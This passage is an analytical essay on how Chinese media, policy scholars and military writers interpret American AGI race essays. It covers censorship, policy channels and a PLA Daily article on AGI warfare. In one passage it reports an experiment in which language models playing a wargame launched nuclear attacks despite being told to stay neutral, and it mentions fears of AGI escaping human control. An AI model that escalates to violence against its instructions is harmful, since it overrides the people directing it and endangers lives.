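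Chinese readers thus fall roughly into two groups. Those who rely on short summaries often get a technical forecast, in which AI improves very quickly and may escape human control, that leaves out the race. Those who read English can read the full essays, because all four are freely accessible in mainland China. Many of the Zhihu commenters had apparently read *AI 2027* in the original, since the only full Chinese translation found in the LessWrong study had 105 views. Analysts at Tsinghua or a ministry's institute are even better able to read the originals. These omissions therefore weaken the case that the race narrative reaches the Chinese public, but they hardly affect the specialists who might brief a minister.

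### Who makes the cuts, and why

Both studies list self-censorship as a likely cause of the cuts. Writers who discuss the Party in the wrong way can lose their accounts or worse, so they avoid the subject without being asked.

There is only weak evidence that the authorities ordered the cuts. An order would probably have produced similar cuts everywhere, but outlets treated the same essays very differently. Some sources discussed China directly, and Zhihu accepted its angry thread as a trending post. A careful censor of Wallstreetcn's translation would probably have removed the lines about defending Taiwan before the sentence about TikTok. The state still has an influence, because writers know what it punishes and censor themselves.

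Readers' tastes explain some of the omissions. AI Frontiers points out that readers of technology news may be more interested in what the next model can do than in geopolitics. This would help explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between states, had the least coverage. The returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund prompted a second wave of Chinese articles on *Situational Awareness* about a year after its publication. An editor might well summarise *AI 2027* as a list of technical milestones to attract readers, rather than to satisfy the censors.

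Self-censorship is the more natural explanation when a translator writes "large state entities" for "CCP", or drops the first item of a ranked list from a supposedly full translation. Taste cannot explain these changes, which save no space and make the text harder to understand. In a short summary such as AI Era's timeline, it is hard to tell whether something was left out because of caution or taste.

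### Censorship as a warning sign

The LessWrong study proposes using changes in censorship to judge how seriously Beijing takes AGI. In April 2025 people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN, even though the scenario includes a democratic revolution and a coup against the Party. If the government came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the study predicts that it would block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those about rivalry with the United States. The government would also tighten control over domestic discussion, making accounts of AI more uniform, and promote an official line on China's AI abilities and ambitions. If the forecasts kept circulating freely, competition over AGI might not yet be a priority.

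A year later there was little sign of such a change. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found that the four essays were still accessible and that coverage varied. It concluded that the state had no coherent narrative about transformative AI.

An open website is weak evidence about the leadership's thinking, though. Commenters on the LessWrong study pointed out that the firewall works from a blacklist and that the censors can take months to block even popular sites. Delay had become a less convincing explanation after 13 months, but the censors may not care about a long English text with a specialist audience. One commenter thought they might distinguish between predicting a coup and advocating one. Another noted that the leaders could be taking AGI very seriously and keeping their strategy off the public internet, in which case the media would look much the same.

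A block could be misleading too. The censors might block the *AI 2027* site because of its coup scenes, without having any view about AGI. They might also be tightening control over everything. Sheehan (2023) observes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the range of subjects considered politically sensitive has grown continuously under Xi Jinping. The evidence that censors were reacting to AGI itself would be stronger if writing about AGI became harder to find while other foreign writing about technology did not.

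State media coverage may be a better guide to the Party's interests than the deletions private writers make. The Party uses its newspapers to tell officials and companies what it cares about, and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) treats the frequency of a term in them as a rough measure of the Party's interest. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) first appeared there in 2017, during a backlash against the news app Toutiao, whose software chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's control of the news. Draft rules on the subject followed in August 2021. If prominent state newspapers began to write regularly about a race to AGI, that would be a stronger sign of the Party's interest than anything either media study found.

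### From readers to policy

Even a million readers would not show that the essays had influenced the government. AI Frontiers suggests that the technology commentators who read them may have significant influence over policymakers and important employees of Chinese AI companies. It relies on research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has traced the origins of several Chinese AI rules, but gives no example of a decision the commentators changed.

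Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a need for new policy. Xi's priorities and the Party's ideology then shape how officials understand the problem and which solutions they will consider. Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do, and finally ministries and Party bodies turn some of their proposals into rules. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. Officials draw on the public argument, but it does not decide policy.

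A rule protecting delivery workers went through this process. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, drawing on work by labour sociologists, described how the algorithms that set couriers' routes and delivery times endangered them. The article went viral and caused a public outcry. Within a year regulators had added protections for couriers and similar workers to their draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules had begun as an attempt to control online news.

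Companies can shape the rules too. The technology company Tencent popularised the milder term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) for what most people called deepfakes, and regulators used it in the title of their 2022 regulation. Sheehan also found that Chinese participants borrowed ideas from abroad, such as New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms. A foreign idea can therefore enter Chinese policy even if no senior official has read the original.

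An idea's influence in China depends more on who supports it than on how many people read it. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, finds that senior scientists and academics often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while Chinese business leaders are less able or eager to shape public debate than American ones. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, wrote that AI should always be under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative made the same demand in almost the same words in October 2023. A few weeks later China signed an international declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but Sheehan was unsure how much that reflected real concern, because Beijing also did not want to be left out of international rule-making.

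The delivery workers' case suggests that Chinese journalism can change policy, but it is a poor guide to the likely effect of *AI 2027*. Sheehan started with finished regulations and worked backward, so his method was bound to find ideas that had succeeded and cannot show how many widely read articles changed nothing. The magazine article also had the support of an angry public, and regulators could easily add its proposal to a rule they were already writing.

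In 2023 Sheehan found the debate on AI regulation unusually open, partly because the questions were new and technical, and saw no sign that Xi was managing the details. Debate on subjects as sensitive as Taiwan is far narrower, and Xi can dictate policy himself when he takes a strong interest. A decision to race the United States for AGI would probably be closer to these subjects, on which WeChat articles have much less influence.

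To show that one of the American essays influenced Beijing, a researcher would have to start from a Chinese decision, as Sheehan did. The decision would need to contain a distinctive idea, such as the deterrence scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that Chinese officials were unlikely to have worked out themselves or taken from American policy. The researcher would then have to find who passed the idea on, most likely scholars whom the ministries consult.

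## How Chinese policy scholars interpret the American race talk

Chinese ministries might consult scholars like Xiao Qian, Cai Cuihong, Lu Chuanying and Di Dongsheng, who work at four different universities. All four have written recently about American AI policy and its talk of a race, but none discusses *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* or the other American essays. They write about export controls, executive orders and the White House's AI plan, and by "the race" they usually mean something Washington is doing.

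They may well have read the essays anyway. Tsinghua's CISS keeps a Chinese-language digest of foreign think-tank articles, which included a summary of a Washington institute's piece on nuclear power for American data centres (CISS 2024). An institute that follows American writing this closely is unlikely to have missed *AI 2027*. But for a scholar who wants to convince a Chinese official of what Washington intends, an executive order is better evidence than a nonprofit's forecast.

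### Xiao Qian on the cost to cooperation

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, treats the race as an American choice that crowds out cooperation. Her essay is the first of five in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (roughly, "Chinese and American AI: Development, Application and Governance"), a June 2026 collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. She writes that a story about "winning the AI race" now dominates American policy debate. In her account, Washington used to focus on governing innovation but now pursues strategic competition through export controls, investment limits and technology alliances.

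Xiao grants that no country wants to fall behind in a technology with so much military and economic importance. But she says AI also creates dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and easier access to dangerous biology. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a rival's technical failure for an attack. If governments treat every advance as a win for one side and a loss for the other, she argues, cooperation on safety will become politically impossible when they need it most. She cites one foreign text, the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns of shared risks. She names no American text about a race.

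In *Beyond the AI Race*, an undated essay in English, Xiao spreads the blame more evenly. She calls the language of a race a "defining feature of bilateral discourse" that affects how officials, companies and the public think in both countries. She argues that it hides how much AI development still depends on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source software, and that it rewards speed over safety. It also leads officials to interpret even defensive measures as offensive, which she warns can become self-reinforcing. This is Jervis's spiral of mistrust, and the closest any of these scholars comes to arguing that race talk helps to cause a race.

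Xiao asks Washington to change its thinking and praises China's openness to dialogue in her Chinese essay, but in her English essay she asks nothing specifically of Washington and leaves out the praise. Her proposals are nearly the same in both: more talks between experts, joint work on safety testing, and a way to communicate after an AI accident. The essays are not translations of each other, and some of the contrast may be because she wrote the Chinese one as Trump's visit to Beijing approached, to address what the two leaders should discuss.

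Both essays are mainly advocacy. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and Xiao recommends more such talks. She has taken part in some, so she has first-hand evidence that Chinese and American experts share many worries about AI. But she gives no example of a Chinese official who made a decision because of the race narrative. Even if she knew of one, she might find it hard to publish because, as Qi Haotian notes in the same collection, Beijing repeatedly says it will not join an AI arms race.

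In the collection, Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, sees signs that Washington wants more than competition. He cites the first talks on AI between the two governments in May 2024, Biden and Xi's agreement that November that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, and both governments' statements after the 2025 summit in Busan. He concludes that both Democrats and Republicans consider contact with China necessary. CISS takes on research for the foreign ministry and other ministries, so officials who ask it about American intentions may hear about these talks and agreements as well as the race.

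Another CISS researcher, Dong Ting, is more suspicious of the safety warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, written for the state newspaper China Daily, Dong (2025) argues that countries now compete over how to define AI's dangers. American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models, she writes, presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. She applies the same reasoning to China and says its call to treat AI safety as a global public good is a narrative that challenges Western dominance. A Chinese reader who agreed with her might discount the extinction ending of *AI 2027* as quickly as its plot about Chinese spies.

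### A bid to keep American dominance

The Chinese state press often explains American alarm as fear of losing first place. Ding Gang, a senior editor at the *People's Daily*, argued this bluntly in an English-language Global Times column, *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025). He compared today's restrictions with CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the socialist bloc. He also called the alarm an unintended acknowledgement of China's progress.

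Ding was answering an article about AI in warfare in the British magazine The Economist. His main reply was that national strategy decides wars and that technology is only a tool. Someone who believed this would have little reason to fear a decisive strategic advantage. But Ding does not consider whether a large enough technological lead could defeat a sound strategy, as Aschenbrenner claims in his comparison with the Gulf War.

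The column is advocacy aimed at foreigners and stays close to the official line. Three months earlier, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian had dismissed a Pentagon report on China's armed forces in much the same terms. According to Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024), Lin said the report was meant to "amplify the 'China threat' narrative" to justify American military supremacy. Officials apply this formula to many subjects, so it is hard to tell from the column what the commentator thinks about AI in particular.

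Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, compares three administrations in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview in Guancha. The first Trump administration targeted individual companies such as Huawei, which it put on the Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Biden's officials tried to limit what China as a whole could build by restricting its access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt a complete American package of chips, models, software and standards.

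Cai concludes that all three administrations saw China as America's most important competitor in AI, and that Americans now argue only about how to compete and how much to sacrifice for it. Among the interests she describes, Nvidia wants to keep selling China all but its best chips, while Anthropic supports strict controls. She recognises that talk of China can also serve local purposes. In a dispute over a data centre in Utah, someone linked the project's opponents to China, an allegation later conceded to have no evidence behind it.

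Cai is well informed and so is unlikely to mistake a company's lobbying for a government plan. That supports the objection that Beijing can dismiss much of the race talk. But this may not reassure her. She believes the rivalry would continue without the lobbying, because both political parties and the main government departments agree on it.

The interviewer also asked Cai about a recent piece by the American AI researcher Gary Marcus, which argued that the United States cannot win the race and should explore international cooperation instead. Her answer is a rare direct response to an American text about the race. She said that Marcus represents neither the American AI industry nor the government. She agreed that no single contest will settle the competition, but she did not think cooperation could replace it, because chips, computing power and military uses of AI remain scarce and strategically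 important. If she judges other writers by the same standard, she would presumably give little weight to Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo, neither of whom speaks for Washington.

Her academic writing on Trump is harsher. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a tool for American development, while Trump treats it as part of national power and a way to display his own. They say he wants to export American AI to make other countries dependent on the United States. They cite his administration's clash with Anthropic in March 2026 as evidence that he puts power ahead of safety. The company objected to the military's use of its products for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

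That example is fairly persuasive, but others are weaker. Cai and Wang also count AI lessons in American schools and retraining for workers among the foundations of Trump's power. Most governments worried about jobs would do something similar. If an analyst can read both a data centre and a school course as a bid for hegemony, it is hard to imagine an American AI policy that would count against the theory.

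Cai's interview first appeared in Chinese, and Fudan later posted a translation, so the difference in her tone does not come from writing in Chinese for one audience and English for another. Her *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") is also in Chinese and is more hopeful than the other two texts. The title refers to the hypothesis that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai argues that linked industries, shared dangers and cooperation between engineers make a simple confrontation over AI unlikely, and she calls the result "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争). A foreigner who translated only one of the three texts could present her as an alarmist or a conciliator, depending on which one they chose.

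In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A New Stage in the US-China AI Contest under Trump 2.0", 2025), Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, and the doctoral student Cai Yue argue that the United States no longer wants merely to stay ahead and now aims at "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). They reason that once models such as DeepSeek's had come close to the best American ones, a modest lead no longer gave Washington enough security, so it tried to cut China off from chips, cloud computing and foreign talent.

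Lu and Cai therefore see China's own progress as one cause of the American race, along with the high cost and uncertain returns of generative AI and the influence of a "technological right" around David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. They say this group presents deregulation as the only way to secure absolute American superiority. But two memos from the White House budget office kept some rules for managing AI risks, which Lu and Cai take as a sign that the administration could not put its strongest rhetoric directly into practice.

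Lu and Cai make less allowance for this when they discuss chips. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in exchange for about 15% of the revenue. Lu and Cai say the sales take business from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei while serving American commercial and security interests. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, took such sales as a sign that Washington is unsure how much AGI matters. Lu and Cai interpret both refusing and agreeing to sell chips as hostile, so such concessions would do little to calm a Chinese official who agreed with them. They also blame the Trump administration for tightening "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president, which slightly weakens their argument that policy turned sharply under Trump.

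### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Eight months later, Lu (2026) wrote about the same rivalry without accusing anyone of seeking hegemony. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* describes two routes that he considers equally rational. The Chinese version in the CISS collection matches the English almost sentence by sentence, so he did not soften the essay for foreigners. The change from 2025 may have more to do with the subject, or with the better relations between the two governments after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026.

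Lu thinks companies cannot develop AGI well by themselves. Nobody knows which technical approach will work, how long it will take or what it will do to society, and private investment may all go into one approach too early. He thinks the state should make a long search affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe, rather than choose the technology itself.

He calls the American answer a "model-centric path". A few large companies concentrate money and computing power on ever more capable models, with AGI as the final goal. The government supports them with research funds, infrastructure and export controls. China follows what he calls a "general-purpose infrastructure path". The state builds computing networks, opens places where companies can try AI, and coordinates ministries so that the technology spreads through industry and public services.

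Lu acknowledges weaknesses in both approaches. The American path may produce breakthroughs sooner, but it leaves little room to change course if the favoured method stops working, and concentrating so much data and computing power in a few companies raises ethical and security concerns. The Chinese path is steadier and easier to control, but coordinating so many bodies becomes expensive, and nobody can say how fast it will produce breakthroughs. Because Lu admits these weaknesses in the Chinese path, the article is probably not just promotion of China's system. But he accepts the aims in Chinese policy documents at face value and gives no evidence that the ministries' coordination works.

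Lu says that AGI is an end point for the United States, while for China it is a basic capability to build into the economy. The second idea is close to the weaker meaning of 通用人工智能, "general-purpose AI", so the two countries in his account may be pursuing different things under one name. An American hawk could quote him as saying that China is on a path to AGI, and a sceptic could quote his remark that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept. The Jamestown Foundation, which thinks AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy, would dispute that remark.

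Lu also reads more about AGI into American policy than the documents contain. He says Washington began preparing for AGI systematically in 2016, and his list of American measures includes the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for AI in science, although its founding order does not mention AGI. The list omits the U.S.-China commission's 2024 call for a race to AGI, and he does not cite Aschenbrenner or any other essayist. He still concluded from official documents alone that the American system is heading for AGI, so he would probably have reached the same view without the essays.

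Cai Cuihong considers this kind of contrast "excessively binary". In the Guancha interview, she says the two countries are becoming more alike, as Americans work on power grids and factory applications while China strengthens its basic research, chips and frontier models. She cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. She points out that the figure leaves out Chinese government money, but it still suggests that the path Lu describes is partly the result of a shortage of capital. If China spreads existing AI because it lacks the chips and capital to build the best models, it might change its approach when it has more of both, regardless of what Americans write.

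### Di Dongsheng on winning abroad

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks China is in a real competition and should set out to win it. His September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, translated by the newsletter Sinification, gives the account of American thinking that most resembles the American essays themselves. He compares that thinking to a Daoist search for immortality. Americans, he writes, expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment, surpass the best experts in every field and then speed up its own evolution. They hope to beat China by building such a model first, and fear that China will do so before them.

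Di calls the result of such a victory a "dimension reduction strike", a term from Liu Cixin's science fiction, in which an advanced civilisation crushes a less advanced one. This is more or less the intelligence explosion followed by a decisive strategic advantage. Di cites the White House plan but none of the essayists, so he may have got the idea from them, from other American writing or from Chinese discussion of it.

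The idea does not seem to frighten him. He suspects that AI will keep approaching the singularity, the point at which machines surpass people, without ever reaching it. He also suspects that the dream of reaching it mainly comforts American companies as Chinese rivals overtake them. He compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, they would be like the government in the worked example that considers AGI a fantasy and holds back no matter what Washington does.

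Di wants China to compete for the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. He expects the side that gathers their data and earns money from them to improve its AI faster. He therefore recommends subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade other governments to adopt Chinese cars, household robots, medical systems and even military software, "even at a loss if necessary". The plan also includes free, open models, and he compares it to Mao's strategy of taking the countryside first and then surrounding the cities.

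Di's proposal has much the same goal as the White House plan, so Washington could easily mistake it for the race it had feared. The two governments could compete fiercely for customers in Brazil or Indonesia without either running a crash programme for AGI. That competition could cost a lot of money and create some ill feeling, but it would not bring superintelligence much closer unless the extra revenue and data were used to build more capable models.

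Di writes for Chinese readers and frequently exchanges views with officials, including those at the foreign ministry and the main economic planning agency, according to Sinification's profile. His essay is policy advocacy, and parts of it are far from the official line, such as his predictions that AI will destroy jobs without replacing them and that governments will end up paying off whoever makes the most trouble. His evidence is uneven. He generalises about Chinese industry from a visit to one robotics company, where a robot café impressed him most, and he attributes Chinese success in algorithms to inborn ethnic talent.

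Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduces the translation, doubts that China is quite as pragmatic as Di suggests. She calls Xi's belief that AI can solve the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence, and she thinks China may have an AI bubble of its own. Di's scepticism about AGI may also be out of date. In 2026 Cai and Wang described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as able to match or surpass professional hackers. A few more models like that could persuade Chinese officials that the singularity is worth racing for, even without the influence of American writing.

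### Reactions to the Manhattan Project comparison

Chinese responses to the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" are hard to find. Cai Cuihong, Di, Xiao and Lu do not mention it. The foreign ministry may have answered a question about it, but any such answer is difficult to trace, and the ministry's statement a month later about the "China threat" narrative concerned the Pentagon's report. American criticism came sooner. On the day the commission reported, Obsolete's newsletter article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* accused it of demanding a militarised race on thin evidence, and Chinese officials could have quoted the article that same day.

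Specialists on American politics know how little power the commission has, which may explain the silence. They may also have discussed the document in internal reports. Still, the American document that most openly called for a race to AGI seems to have drawn little published Chinese commentary, which weakens the case that its wording alone alarmed Beijing.

The Genesis Mission got a much bigger response when Trump launched it in November 2025. A team at Fudan's AI governance centre published a Chinese analysis within about a month, followed by an English summary. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare the programme to Apollo and the Manhattan Project as a nationwide mobilisation, and see an American "sense of urgency and strategic ambition" in it. Wang Yibo, a member of that team, also wrote the harsher article with Cai Cuihong, which says that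 Genesis "is regarded" as a national mobilisation. The phrase suggests a widely held view, but its footnote leads back to the Fudan team.

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, the civilian intelligence service's institute, rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, argues that the project succeeded under particular historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit competition in AI. The article was published in English on the website China-US Focus, so Li may have wanted to discourage Americans as much as to analyse them. But if the institute tells its ministry the same thing, it is advising officials that they need not copy the American programme.

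The most alarmed response came from scientists. In *智能时代的"呼吸主权"* ("'Breathing Sovereignty' in the Age of Intelligence"), Ge Jingwei and Wang Fei-Yue (2025) write that technological competition has become a struggle over a nation's basic capacity to survive. Wang works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where researchers could benefit if officials took the threat seriously. Even so, he and Ge think the main danger is a lack of independent standards and ways of evaluating research. China could address that without a crash programme for AGI.

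No foreign ministry comment on Genesis is easy to find either. The nearest official statement is from April 2026, when a reporter asked about American accusations over AI laboratories' intellectual property. In Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls the accusations "utterly groundless" and tells Washington to drop its prejudices. He was defending Chinese companies against a specific charge, so his answer is not evidence of how the ministry interprets American plans for AGI.

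Genesis is the clearest case here of American wording influencing a Chinese interpretation. The comparison with the Manhattan Project came from the order itself, and Xin and colleagues repeated it. However, they described Genesis as an effort to remake American science, not as a secret bid for superintelligence. The order's wording also carried more authority than the commission's, because the president issued the order and it put a federal department to work.

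## How military and security institutes write about AGI

American writing about AGI matters most if it frightens the Chinese officers and intelligence analysts who tell the leadership what the United States could do to China. Officers have to ask how the United States would use a lead in AI in a war, while civilian scholars can treat it as a matter of trade or prestige. These officers and analysts publish little about AGI, but a few of their articles are available.

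### An article in the army's newspaper

The clearest example is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. It appeared on 21 January 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Both authors work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's military awards.

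The newspaper's editors check that articles agree with Party and military positions, so they evidently found this one acceptable, but like other officers' articles it is not policy. It ran in a column on "intelligentized" warfare that had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. "Intelligentization" is the PLA's word for using weapons systems based on AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, calls it the focus of China's recent military reforms.

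Rong and Hu mean AGI in the strong sense. They write out 通用人工智能 once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note explains as human-level intelligence.

Rong and Hu argue that AGI would be more than an "enabling" (赋能) technology, the term Chinese economic plans use for AI that improves existing industries. Many people, they write, expect AGI to make existing weapons smarter without bringing about a military revolution, much as cyberweapons fell short of the early hopes for them. Rong and Hu disagree, mainly because they expect AGI to speed up science and technology as a whole. They predict fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are good at attacking and hard to defend against. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade also relies on faster research, but Rong and Hu give no dates and do not predict that one country will dominate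 the rest.

Rong and Hu also ask whether AGI could end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so a machine that prevented such mistakes might prevent wars. Rong and Hu answer that not all wars begin this way, and that better predictions could make people overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. They also reason that if AGI gives the attacker an advantage, the best defence is to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas and make war more likely. Jervis made the same point about situations where attack is easier than defence. Rong and Hu present this incentive as a danger and do not advise the PLA to strike first, although an American who read only their sentence about striking first might think they did.

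They also expect an arms race broader than a contest between two great powers. AGI would be easier to obtain and use than nuclear weapons, they argue, and recent wars have already led many small and medium-sized countries to buy drones in large numbers. They worry that countries with weaker technology will send immature AGI weapons into battle.

Rong and Hu are unsure whether anyone could control AGI. They argue that if commanders do not let it fire weapons by itself, it will deter enemies much less, but if they do, machines will decide who lives and dies. They cite an experiment in which language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even when told to take a neutral posture. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They conclude that AI must remain under human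 control and be "aligned" with human values.

Rong and Hu end the article by warning that, besides learning to work with AGI, the PLA must give priority to guarding against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike" (突袭). The translator, who published an annotated English version on LessWrong, says the word means a sudden attack like an ambush, not an unexpected technical advance. Rong and Hu never name the adversary, but their readers would probably think first of the United States.

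In the worked example, fear of being left behind was enough to make Beijing race. Rong and Hu's warning could have the same effect, because it gives a Chinese leader reason to fear the consequences of an American AGI programme, even though they don't say whether one exists.

### Two months after the commission's report

The article appeared two months after the U.S.-China commission called for a race to AGI. It may have been a reply, but the timing fits equally well with a long-running column on military AI covering AGI independently, since Chinese technology media were also full of the subject then.

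The sources that Rong and Hu name suggest that they were not drawing on the commission. Besides Blainey and Hinton, they discuss the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that AI could manipulate people through language. They also attribute the wargame experiment to Cornell University, but the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern University and the Hoover Institution. Cornell hosts the website where the researchers had posted their paper. Press reports often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have known the experiment only from the press.

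Foreign writing about AI had therefore reached two teachers of China's senior commanders, but the works they cited were about the dangers of AI and the causes of war. They mentioned neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner. They could have read them without saying so, since newspaper articles have no footnotes and an officer might prefer to cite a historian rather than an American government body. But the only evidence that the race narrative inspired the article is its date.

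If the American texts had alarmed the PLA in early 2025, more articles like this should have followed, but the translator found none in public. Military writers in 2025 and 2026 were more interested in practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting sensors to command systems. Discussion of AGI may have continued in secret, and the translator still thinks it wrong to assume that China's top leaders do not think strategically about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race a fiction, acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defence sector.

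Spending would be better evidence than essays. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a page from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a study of thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. A similar study of later years could check whether military orders for AGI research rose after the American texts appeared, though it would miss secret contracts.

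### Chinese anxiety before the race narrative

Hu was already worried about falling behind in 2016. In an article that year, he argued that an army can catch up in mechanisation by replacing its equipment, and in information technology by gradually building it up, but that AI is different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not leave enough time. His argument is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and it came eight years before Aschenbrenner's manuscript. Hu was responding to American military software called Deep Green and to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

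Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University quotes this passage in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the authors worked for military institutes, universities or companies. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count how often words appeared and identify which ones appeared next to each other.

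Ninety of the 140 articles (64%) mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Zeng concludes that the writers saw it as the standard for measuring China's progress, a model to copy, and a source of anxiety. They generally thought China was behind and wrote about closing the gap rather than overtaking the United States. At the time, many people in Washington believed that China was winning or had already won.

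The anxiety grew quickly after 2014. The first article, from 1988, had already called for "some sense of urgency" about American decision-making software, but Chinese writers showed little interest until 2015. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset, a strategy for using new technology to keep an advantage over rivals such as China and Russia. AlphaGo's victories and two White House papers on AI followed in 2016. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans meant to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

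Chinese military writers took a speech by an American defence secretary and two US government papers as evidence of what Washington intended, and some called for a faster Chinese effort in response. This supports the second and third premises of the self-fulfilling argument, at least for official statements about military AI. But AlphaGo was also an influence, and it was a working program rather than a statement. Interest rose so soon after both AlphaGo and the strategy that a count of articles cannot separate their effects.

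The sample also exaggerates the alarm. People who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it, and many of them work for institutions that would benefit from more spending on it. A few were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily, based on a vague idea of what it could do, might bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". More than a third of the articles did not mention the United States.

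The study's dates limit its use further. *International Affairs* published it in March 2025, but the articles it examines stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out and two years before *Situational Awareness*, so they cannot show how Chinese officers reacted to the race narrative about AGI. But they show that many Chinese military writers were already anxious about American AI, which makes it harder to argue that later essays created that anxiety.

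Zeng argues that stories about an AI race have made both China and the United States feel insecure and invest more in military AI, and that the resulting security dilemma could lead to conflict and become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The evidence that this happened in China comes from what authors recommended, and includes no military budget or programme that grew because of an American text.

Zeng's later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), describes how ChatGPT made Chinese observers anxious about losing ground to the United States but also raised fears for the Party's ideology and its hold on power. China responded partly by regulating generative AI to protect stability at home. An American success can thus lead Beijing to put new limits on its own AI companies, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a frightened government simply races.

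### Falling behind as a security risk

The intelligence service's institute, CICIR, counts slow progress in AI as a danger in itself. In December 2024 the head of the office of its centre for national security research published an essay on AI in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The Party's propaganda department had approved the centre's creation. According to an English summary in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the risks the essay covers include attacks that trick AI systems, decisions nobody can explain, deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption and developing AI more slowly than other countries.

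The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a single essay can easily cover the dangers of a faulty product and of a stronger rival. This helps explain why slow development can appear on the same list as deepfakes. An analyst who uses the word in both senses can count building AI faster as a way to make China safer.

However, the essay does not advise racing at any cost, and it rejects the policy of developing first and governing later. It recommends preventing the misuse of AI in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, making AI systems easier to understand, and setting up an international institution for AI under the United Nations. It does not directly discuss AI escaping human control, which Rong and Hu raised in the army's newspaper the following month. Concordia AI takes the essay as a sign that some Chinese security experts want international cooperation on safety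 while still seeking technological parity with the United States.

Parity is a less threatening goal than dominance, but it lets American plans directly influence Chinese ones. If CICIR's analysts want China to keep up, they will think China needs to do more whenever the United States does more. They could reach that conclusion without believing in superintelligence or reading an American forecast.

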